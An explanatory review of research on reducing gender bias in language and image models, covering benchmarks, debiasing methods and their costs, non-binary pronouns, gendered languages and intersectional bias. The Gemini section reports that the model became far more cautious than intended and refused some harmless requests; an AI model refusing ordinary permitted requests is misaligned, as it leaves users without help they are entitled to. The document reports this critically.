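Phi-4-mini became less biased on BBQ but lost much of its ability to find answers in the text. Qwen3 had little bias on ambiguous questions before the training and more after it. Lan and colleagues were testing GenderAlign as a rival to their own method, so they may not have found the settings that suit it best. Their method trains a model to give the same answer whether or not a stereotype appears in its prompt. It did better on Phi-4-mini but still left the stereotype score at 64.4.

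Instructions and training can also complement each other. When Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on GenderAlign, the training reduced bias more than FaIRMaker's instructions did on questions like those in the training data, but less on BBQ. Using both reduced bias further on both tests and restored the quality of ordinary answers, which the training had lowered.

### How ChatGPT answers women and men

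OpenAI's study tested models that the company had already trained on a much larger scale. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names, which it can store and use in later conversations. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

They took 1.1 million real first messages from paying users and had six OpenAI models answer them as if the user had a typically female or male name. They then gave GPT-4o pairs of answers, without indicating which was for whom, and had it classify whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. An example would be suggesting an education project to a woman and an engineering project to a man who made the same ambiguous request.

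Chatbots vary their answers, so such a pair can arise by chance. Suppose the model suggests education half the time and engineering the other half, whatever the name. A quarter of the pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones, which gives zero in this example.

On a random sample of messages, the net rate was below 0.1% of answer pairs for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers to women and men. When people judged 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes, their ratings correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4o's, so the automatic judge seems reasonable for this purpose.

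The team also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On the 19 tasks they chose, including several in which bias was relatively common, the final models had between a third and a twelfth as much bias. In one example, the prompt was "What is 44:4". Before this stage, GPT-4o mini described it to "Melissa" as a ratio of adults to infants and to "Anthony" as something related to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model gave both of them the answer to 44 divided by 4, which is 11.

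This is the best evidence that later training reduces bias in a product people use, although it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. In the example, the model also got better at arithmetic, which left less room for stereotypes. OpenAI was studying its own models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work on the same private messages. The test also changed only the name, so it would miss unequal treatment caused by any differences in how women and men write or what they ask about.

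A low rate across all chats can also hide a larger problem in one kind of request, such as writing résumés, where the Bocconi study found differences even in newer models.

### Stereotypes that survive the training

The main objection to both approaches is that a model may learn to avoid openly prejudiced answers but keep its stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models trained this way, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3. GPT-4 looked almost perfectly fair on existing tests. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it correctly answered that there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

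The researchers then adapted the psychological test behind WEAT. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), scores the result like this:

bias = share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype − 1

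The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if every word goes against it. In one example, GPT-4 had to assign 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the girl's seven subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the boy's seven were in science and mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. All eight models linked science with boys. The larger models tended to show stronger stereotypes overall, across race, gender, religion and health.

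In a second test, which measured decisions, each model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Seven of the eight models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. Yet GPT-4 overwhelmingly answered no when asked whether women are bad at managing people.

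In the preprint, the association score also helped predict GPT-4's decisions. Across all the stereotypes tested, the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced the decision that followed.

One objection to the word test is that it forces the model to pick a name when there is no right answer, and the stereotype may be the only pattern available. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model to score zero, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They also found less bias when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. Marcuzzi and colleagues later found the same difference between isolated and comparative questions on other tests.

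*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) objects to the comparison with human prejudice, because the psychological test measures how fast people respond, whereas a chatbot's list of words is only its final answer. The paper instead measures how much reasoning a model writes when a pairing goes against a stereotype. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing the two scores directly. Their preprint called their measure "implicit bias", but the published version calls it a word association test.

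It's also unclear how much the associations matter in practice. A 2024 study by Kirsten Morehouse and others, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, found that GPT-4 had gender stereotypes about occupations but that these did not strongly affect tasks such as judging cover letters. A model may also be able to identify its own bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked a follow-up question. GPT-4 mostly failed to do this when Bai and colleagues asked it to review its answers, so the wording of the question probably matters.

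These replies weaken the claim that a chatbot has hidden prejudice like a person's, but a model that passes one kind of test may still fail another. Qwen3's results show this without relying on psychology. Before Lan and colleagues changed the model, its bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions was only 0.14, but it preferred the stereotyped option in 67.5% of StereoSet's gender items. More reasoning may not help either. Jia, Wen and colleagues used the tests from Bai and colleagues on ten models in medical settings. All ten showed bias, most strongly about race and social class, and step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly reduce it.

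### Rewriting requests for pictures

With image generators, companies can change the user's request before the model receives it. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a fix for its image generator, DALL-E 2. If a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without mentioning race or gender, the system would show a wider range of people. OpenAI's post *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

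OpenAI didn't explain how the fix worked, but the system was apparently adding words such as "female" or "black" to the end of prompts without showing users. Users soon noticed that when they asked for a person holding a sign and didn't specify its text, some signs had those words on them. In 2023, ChatGPT began rewriting users' requests in more detail before passing them to DALL-E 3.

Rewriting requests takes little work and gives the company direct control over who appears. If the program adds "woman" to half of all requests for a surgeon, about half the surgeons will be women, whatever the image model learned from its training data. But the model stays the same, so it may still draw those women in a stereotyped way. The program also has to recognise when the user's request already makes clear who should appear.

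Google's attempt to avoid bias in Gemini's images failed in February 2024. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943, Gemini drew some as Black men and Asian women, and requests for a pope produced a woman. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had wanted users who asked for football players or someone walking a dog to see a range of people, but its tuning had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

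Raghavan mentions only "tuning" in his post, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from rewritten prompts. Some users did report that Gemini had shown them prompts with added ethnicities and genders. In August 2024, Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again, at first for paying users and with a newer image model.

The episode is an example of overcorrection, but it doesn't show that varying the people in pictures is always a mistake. A request for "a firefighter" leaves gender open and a request for a historical pope doesn't, so a single rule will fail on one of these requests, just as a single correction for all jobs fails in hiring.

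Image generators still differed widely in 2025. DALL-E's chief nursing officers were split almost evenly between women and men, which is about what assigning gender at random with equal odds would produce. That would be consistent with OpenAI's practice of rewriting prompts, though the study of hospital leaders didn't test this explanation. Midjourney's nursing officers and the doctors in Hartley and Fisher's pictures were much less evenly split.

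## What do the fixes cost, and does any one work best?

Researchers who propose a debiasing method usually choose the models and measures used to test it. Teams that compared many methods found that none worked best overall, and in many of their tests the method did not reduce the bias at all. A method can also make a model worse at its task, strengthen a different bias, or cause the model to ignore gender where it matters. How much harm a method does depends heavily on the kind of method and the task.

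### Five methods on early language models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) applied five methods to BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT. They included nullspace projection and extra training on gender-swapped text. SentenceDebias removes a gender direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, but from the representations of whole sentences. Dropout continues the model's training while randomly switching off more of its parts than usual, in the hope that it will unlearn some associations.

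Self-Debias leaves the model unchanged. It gives the model a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" and records which words become more likely. It then makes those words less likely when the model writes normally.

The researchers measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentence pairs that differ in only a few words, where one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. A score of 50 is ideal on both tests. The researchers also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The table gives the results for gender. BERT's perplexity is calculated differently, so it can't be compared with GPT-2's.

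| Method | BERT: StereoSet | BERT: CrowS-Pairs | BERT: perplexity | GPT-2: StereoSet | GPT-2: CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 4.5 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| Gender swapping | 59.6 | 56.1 | 4.1 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 57.3 | 51.2 | 6.2 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 52.3 | 5.5 | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 |
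| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 52.3 | 4.5 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |

Meade and colleagues call Self-Debias the strongest method, largely because it also worked on race and religion. For gender alone, nullspace projection lowered all four stereotype scores more than Self-Debias did, but it raised perplexity by about 40% on both models. SentenceDebias produced the largest drop on StereoSet but more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. Changes of a point or so mean little, because scores on these tests can vary that much for other reasons, such as retraining the same model.

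Because of these losses, the researchers doubt that some of the methods really reduced bias. StereoSet's combined score is meant to penalise a loss of language ability, but it would not have shown the problem. SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's language score only from 91.0 to 87.4, so the combined score would have risen from about 68 to 77 even though the model became far worse at predicting ordinary text.

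The loss in performance almost disappeared on practical tasks. When the researchers trained the debiased versions of BERT and GPT-2 further on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, their average scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original models' scores or improved. The researchers suggest that the extra training lets a model relearn whatever debiasing removed. But Kaneko and colleagues found that a model can relearn its bias in the same way.

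### Seventeen methods on classifiers

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods, some of them versions of the same one. The classifiers used tables of facts about people to predict things like income, credit risk and reoffending. Three of the eight tasks concerned bias by sex, and the others race or age. The researchers tried seven kinds of classifier and repeated every combination 50 times.

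Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases. This rose to 59% when fairness was measured by the gap in selection rates, but fell to 24% when it was measured by the gap in overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases, though some of these drops may have been small, since even a small drop can be statistically significant with 50 repetitions.

To judge whether a loss of accuracy was worthwhile, Chen and colleagues compared each method with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. If every prediction becomes "reject", women and men are selected at the same rate, but the model is useless. Any serious method should lose less accuracy than the baseline for the same reduction in the gap between women and men. In 25% of runs, the methods they tested made both fairness and performance worse.

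By this standard the best method was reweighting, which either improved both fairness and performance or beat the crude method in 77% of runs. Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others, without editing the data. In the income data, 31% of men, 11% of women and about 25% of people overall have high incomes. Reweighting counts each high-income woman as about 2.3 people (25/11) and each high-income man as 0.8 (25/31), so that high incomes are equally common among women and men. Even this method made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs.

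A different method, Fairway, gave the best trade-off more often than any of the other 16, but it did so in only 30% of comparisons. It removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together. For sex bias, the best method depended heavily on the data. Optimized Pre-processing came first in 77% of comparisons on reoffending data and in none on income or credit data, so a researcher who tested it only on reoffending could truthfully report that it works very well. An employer would therefore have to try several methods on its own data.

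### When one bias falls and another rises

Most of these tests measured only the bias the fix was meant to reduce. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for spillover, where a fix aimed at one bias changes another. They tested four methods on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of 160 experiments, they aimed one method at one kind of stereotype (gender, profession, race or religion), then measured all four kinds with StereoSet.

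The methods worked as follows:

- **Logit steering** removes a bias direction from the model's activations at the next-to-last layer.
- **Activation patching** does the same at each of the last five layers.
- **Prompt debiasing** tells the model to avoid the stereotype and gives examples, such as that an engineer could be any gender.
- **BiasEdit** changes the weights in one layer to make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely, while trying to preserve the model's other predictions.

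BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Together, the four methods lowered it in just under half of the 160 experiments. The comparison favours BiasEdit, because the researchers trained it on examples from StereoSet itself. It also puts prompt debiasing at a disadvantage, because seven of the ten models were base versions that had not been trained to follow instructions.

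The results look worse on StereoSet's combined score, which also counts the model's command of language. That score improved significantly for the targeted stereotype in only 20.6% of experiments. For the other three kinds of stereotype, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. Fixes aimed at profession lowered the combined score for profession by an average of 3.2 points. Fixes aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.7 points and the profession score by 3.2.

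Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and the smaller ones generally lost the most coherence. Qwen 2.5 3B became both less coherent and more stereotyped.

Chand and colleagues do not highlight a comparable average loss from fixes aimed at gender. But fixes aimed at other biases affected gender stereotypes more than any others except religious ones. Part of this may be chance, because the test had only 242 items on gender and 78 on religion, compared with 976 on race. One changed answer moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points and the score for race by 0.1.

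The researchers think spillover happens because a model doesn't store gender, race and religion separately. Texts about religion often mention gender roles and ethnic groups, so changing how a model represents one subject disturbs the others. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly, and they use small models and a single benchmark with known faults. The researchers' conclusion that every fix involves a trade-off goes beyond their evidence, since some fixes reduced both the targeted stereotype and others.

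In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) show more clearly what can happen when a fix targets gender. They used direct preference optimisation, the training method behind GenderAlign, to teach three models the right answers to 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions. Then they tested the models on BBQ's other subjects, such as age, disability and race.

Overall accuracy rose on every subject for all three models. But on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, all three got worse at questions about physical appearance:

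| Model | Gender, ambiguous: before | Gender, ambiguous: after | Appearance, ambiguous: before | Appearance, ambiguous: after | Appearance, answer in the text: before | Appearance, answer in the text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.6% | 99.4% | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% | 100% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

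Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Combining both kinds of question in an audit would have hidden all of these losses.

The last two columns suggest one possible cause. The training made the models much better at finding an answer about someone's appearance when the text contained it, and it may also have made them more likely to name a person when it didn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose by 11.6 points.

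Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the new wrong answers followed stereotypes. They also trained and tested on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from learning its format.

Classifiers have the same problem. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhenpeng Chen and others, which found that fixes for bias on one trait made classifiers less fair on another in 57.5% of cases on average.

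### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A gap between women and men can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a fix makes a group worse off without this being necessary to help anyone else. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have lung cancer, and a screening program finds more of the men's cases:

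| | Cancers found in men | Cancers found in women | Gap | Healthy people called for scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 90 | 70 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Men's rate lowered | 70 | 70 | 0 | 700 |
| Rates meet in the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 950 |
| At least 85 found in each group | 90 | 85 | 5 | 1,300 |

The second row is perfectly equal, but the program misses 20 more cancers and no woman is better off. In the third row, ten more women and ten fewer men get a diagnosis, although the program could have found the women's cancers without missing the men's.

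Ordinary accuracy makes this problem worse, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan each count as one error. The second row has 760 errors (60 missed cancers and 700 unnecessary scans) and the third has 990. A method that maximizes accuracy while closing the gap would therefore select the second row, which is the worst for patients.

Methods usually change the predictions in both groups that the model is least sure about, because this reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. When they set Fairlearn to equalize selection rates on the income data, it raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Researchers often report only the size of the remaining gap, so readers can't see that one group is worse off. A review cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues found that most methods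 in computer vision closed the gap by finding fewer of the correct cases in every group.

One proposal is to set a minimum standard for each group instead of requiring equality. The last row of the table shows this with a minimum of 85 cancers found. The men already meet it, so making their screening worse would gain nothing. On the income data, raising the minimum selection rate increased women's rate until it matched men's, without lowering men's. For the same gap between the groups, setting a minimum usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does. The screening program would also need money for 300 more scans, and someone has to decide how high the minimum should be.

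The argument is strongest in medicine, where diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another. It is weaker in hiring, because an employer with ten vacancies who hires one more woman has to hire one fewer man. The proposed method also sets a separate cutoff for each group, which American employers can't legally do with test scores. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an unfair privilege or to put temporary pressure on a company to improve its system.

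### When gender should make a difference

Some questions have different right answers for women and men. The American military draft applies only to men, and a model that answers as if it applied to everyone is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. A model could do well on most of these benchmarks and still make mistakes like the one about the draft.

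They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law lets an employer consider religion or sex. The other four are about values, such as which of two assumptions about people would do more harm. In each set, the right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and the same in the other half.

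The researchers calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model gets right. Context awareness also takes account of distinctions the model should not have made:

context awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made in the second half)

If a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions, its difference awareness is 0.6. If it also distinguishes between them in 200 of the other 1,000, its context awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

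Of the ten models tested, Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on existing fairness tests, with scores between 0.95 and 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Models with more general knowledge had better context awareness, but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models four instructions against bias, including one in which Tamkin and colleagues stated that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could seek asylum, perhaps because the instructions made the models less likely to turn both groups away.

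The scores fell most on the questions about values, but those drops are weaker evidence of harm than the wrong answers about facts. One set of these questions asks whether a group that is underrepresented in an occupation deserves extra help, and people disagree about that. A model that has just been told not to consider race or sex is also following its instructions when it answers no.

Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness, but they also led the models to make distinctions where they shouldn't. The scores combine gender with race, religion and other traits, so they don't show how large the problem is for gender alone. The benchmark also leaves out medicine, where a patient's sex can matter.

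### When the costs are small

Some fixes reduce a model's performance very little on some tasks. Gender swapping barely lowered the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' coreference program on ordinary documents, LEACE did little harm to a classifier that recognised occupations from biographies, and reweighting usually gave a good trade-off between bias and performance on tabular data. These tasks are all narrow and have recorded right answers, so researchers can measure exactly how much a fix reduces performance.

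The reply is less convincing for general language models, which have many abilities that a fix could damage. Training on GenderAlign, for example, badly damaged Phi-4-mini's ability to find answers in a text. But large losses aren't inevitable. Of the four models whose activations Karvonen and Marks edited, only the smallest lost more than about a point on general knowledge, and Chand and colleagues also found that smaller models tended to lose more coherence. The much larger models behind today's chatbots may therefore lose less, though neither team tested a fix of this kind on them.

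Some of the measured loss in accuracy may also not be a real loss. Accuracy usually means agreement with the recorded answers, which can be biased. At St George's, a fairer program would have agreed with the admissions panel less often, so it would have looked less accurate.

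## Which people and languages do the methods leave out?

Most debiasing methods treat gender as binary, are designed for English text, and consider gender separately from traits such as age and race. They can therefore fail non-binary people, produce ungrammatical sentences in other languages, and miss bias against older women.

*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) examined 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. Of the 126 papers collected first, 118 (94%) considered only men and women, as did 41 of the 50 (82%) in a later sample. About half the papers in each group never explained what they meant by gender. Over 80% of the first group dealt only with English, though work on other languages was much more common in the second. Most papers looked at gender alone, and the few that combined it with another trait mostly studied race in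 the United States.

### People who are neither men nor women

Non-binary people have a gender that is not simply male or female. In English, many use the singular "they", and some use newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ze". Others use "he" or "she", so a pronoun doesn't always indicate a person's gender.

In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI tried out three kinds of language tool. For each tool, more than 84% could think of a way it might harm non-binary people. A common worry was misgendering, or referring to someone with words that don't match their gender. Another was that a résumé scanner might reject applicants because it didn't recognise their chosen names as names. The survey was small and all but two respondents were white, so it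 is better evidence of possible harms than of how common they are.

Models also have little text with non-binary pronouns to learn from. Dev and colleagues counted over 15 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, 4.8 million of "she", 4.9 million of "they" and about 4,500 of "xe". Many uses of "they" were plural, and "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation.

### Why a line from male to female is not enough

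Bolukbasi and colleagues treat gender as a line between "he" and "she" and move neutral words to the middle. "Nonbinary" also belongs near the middle, so its position on the line doesn't distinguish it from words like "table" that have nothing to do with gender.

Suppose each word vector has two numbers. The first runs from −1 for female to 1 for male, and the second is higher for words that often appear near insults. "Table" might be (0, 0) and "nonbinary" (0, 0.8). Neutralising sets the first number to zero, which changes neither word, so "nonbinary" stays linked to insults. A test that only compares a word's distance from male and female words would show no bias in either word.

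Dev and colleagues found something similar in real vectors. Words such as "transman" and "genderqueer" had more unpleasant associations than words like "male" and "female", with a WEAT score of 0.92. But words for non-binary people had little connection with any occupation. The cosine between "nonbinary" and "doctor" was 0.04, compared with 0.81 for "man" and 0.79 for "woman". A test of job stereotypes, the most common kind, would therefore miss the main problem. (Vectors for such rare words are also unreliable, so the exact figures don't mean much.)

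Calado argues in *Some Myths About Bias* that methods based on word vectors treat bias as zero-sum between two symmetrical genders. On a single line between "he" and "she", moving a word away from one always moves it towards the other. LEACE, by contrast, can equalise the averages of more than two groups, but it needs enough labelled examples of each group.

Gender swapping has a similar problem because its word lists give each word only one partner. A longer list isn't enough to add "they" as a third option. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) explains that "his" can become either "their" or "theirs", and that some verbs have to change while others stay the same. For example, "He grows roses and his garden is full" becomes "They grow roses and their garden is full".

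Even paired male and female words are often unequal. Devinney and colleagues point out that "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" isn't. They also object to researchers who call "he gave birth" meaningless or biologically wrong, because some trans men give birth. Such sentences are rare, but a program that deleted them all as errors would delete some true ones.

### How newer models handle "they" and "xe"

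Language models have become much better at using the pronouns that people ask for. In a 2021 test by Dev and colleagues, BERT picked the right pronoun 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze", even though the previous sentence used another form of the same pronoun.

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models on a more explicit version of this task. Each question stated a person's pronouns, such as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" for Aamari, and left a gap for the model to fill. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model saw no worked examples.

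| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

In a 2023 version of the test, older models averaged 31% for "they" and under 8% for newer pronouns. DeepSeek-V3 probably did badly because it misinterpreted the task, since its scores rose to 78% for "he" and 93% for "xe" after a few worked examples. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that it was trained on less English, but that is hard to believe because at first it got even "he" wrong four times out of five.

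The task is easy because the pronouns appear just before the gap and the text mentions nobody else. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment from 2024 in which adding one sentence about another person cut models' accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no mistakes.

Models also do worse with people who aren't called "he" or "she" when they rewrite a text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn short texts into journalism or make them funnier. When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often introduced a gender, usually the stereotyped one. A social worker of unstated gender became a "nice lady". Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner for "the husband", became a woman, apparently because the model assumed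 that anyone with a husband is a woman.

GPT-4o did almost perfectly with "they" in one test but often replaced it in another. A company that checked only whether its model could fill in the right pronoun would not have noticed the replacements. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Languages in which gender runs through the sentence

In Spanish, "the German engineer is very skilled" is *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* for a man and *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta* for a woman. The article, the noun and both adjectives change. A program that changes only *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* produces *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, which is ungrammatical.

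Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solved most of this problem in four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence to find each word's basic form, its grammatical tags (such as "masculine singular") and the word it depends on.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words must change to agree with it.
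4. Put those words into their new forms.

For the third step, they gave every possible set of tags a probability:

P(tags) ∝ product over all words of φ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

Here mᵢ stands for a word's tags and mⱼ for those of the word it depends on. ψ is high when the two sets of tags agree as the language requires, and the program learns these rules of agreement from sentences that linguists have analysed. φ is greater than 1 if a word keeps its old tags and equals 1 if it doesn't, so the program changes as little as it can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agreement multiplies the score by 10 and keeping the old tags multiplies it by 3. Once *ingeniero* has become *ingeniera*, keeping *alemán* scores 3 and changing it to *alemana* scores 10, so the program changes it.

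The method produced the right form for about 90% of the other words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with 86% and 84% for simple handwritten rules. Most of those words didn't need to change. The improvement is clearer among the Spanish words that did need a new gender, of which the method found 74% and the rules found 51%. The method made mistakes on phrases like *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer") because it couldn't detect that both nouns referred to the same person.

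Zmigrod and colleagues then trained small language models on the altered text. Stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5 in Spanish. Plain swapping reduced stereotyping in only some of the languages and could also teach a model bad grammar. The Spanish model trained on plainly swapped text assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* than to the correct *El ingeniero bueno*.

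Grammatical gender can also help a model. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on German, in which a male vet is *der Tierarzt* and a female vet is *die Tierärztin*. The models had to reuse the pronoun given earlier for a person, in most cases after sentences about someone else. They were right 67% of the time for *er* (he) and 63% for *sie* (she), which was not a significant difference. English models do better with "he" than with "she". Mewes and colleagues think the German nouns help by repeating the person's gender.

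German has no settled way to refer to a non-binary person. Mewes and colleagues tested seven models on two newer pronouns, and the models were right 67% of the time for *xier* but only 23% for *en*. The models almost never used either pronoun, even after a gender-neutral noun, unless it had already appeared in the text. None of them was a reasoning model or had gone through the extensive later training that chatbots get.

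Translating an English test can also underestimate bias in other languages. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared a German translation of an English test with a new test written for German. Scores above 50% indicate bias. Eight older models averaged 49.3% on the translation, which alone would suggest no overall bias, but 56.3% on the new test.

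### Google Translate

Translation programs face a different problem when one language leaves gender open and the other doesn't. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", but Google Translate used to turn *o bir doktor* into "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, explains that the program learned from hundreds of millions of translations on the web and gave only one answer even when both genders were possible, so it repeated the bias in those translations.

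In December 2018 Google Translate began to show both feminine and masculine versions of some translations. According to VentureBeat's *Google Translate now returns both feminine and masculine translations*, the change covered translations from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and of Turkish phrases and sentences into English.

The first Turkish system needed a separate program to detect whether a sentence left gender open, and building one took a lot of data. In 2020 Google introduced a method that translates first, then rewrites the result, for example changing "he is a doctor" to "she is a doctor". VentureBeat's *Google debuts AI in Google Translate that addresses gender bias* reports that this made the detector unnecessary. Google used the method to add translations from English into Spanish and from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English.

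Showing both versions works well for a single sentence, because the user often knows which one is right. It works less well for longer texts, because a page that mentions ten people of unstated gender has 1,024 possible versions. A program that translates whole documents therefore still needs a default. Google's two versions also left out non-binary people, although Kuczmarski told VentureBeat in 2018 that work on this had begun. Both systems are older than today's chatbots, which may translate such sentences differently.

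### Older women and other combined groups

A system can treat women and men equally on average, and older and younger people equally on average, but still treat older women badly. In this invented example, an employer selects half of all applicants:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 of 400 (45%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Women | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
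| Everyone | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |

An employer might select older women half as often as older men or younger women. If older women are a small group, their low rate has little effect on the average for all women or for all older people, so an audit by gender alone or by age alone would find little or no gap.

ChatGPT's handling of résumés shows why age and gender need to be studied together. In the 2025 *Nature* study by Guilbeault and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote résumés in which women were younger than men. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* adds that ChatGPT also gave the women less experience, and rated older men highest even when it started with the same information about both sexes. In the online images examined in the *Nature* study, the age gap was largest in well-paid, high-status occupations.

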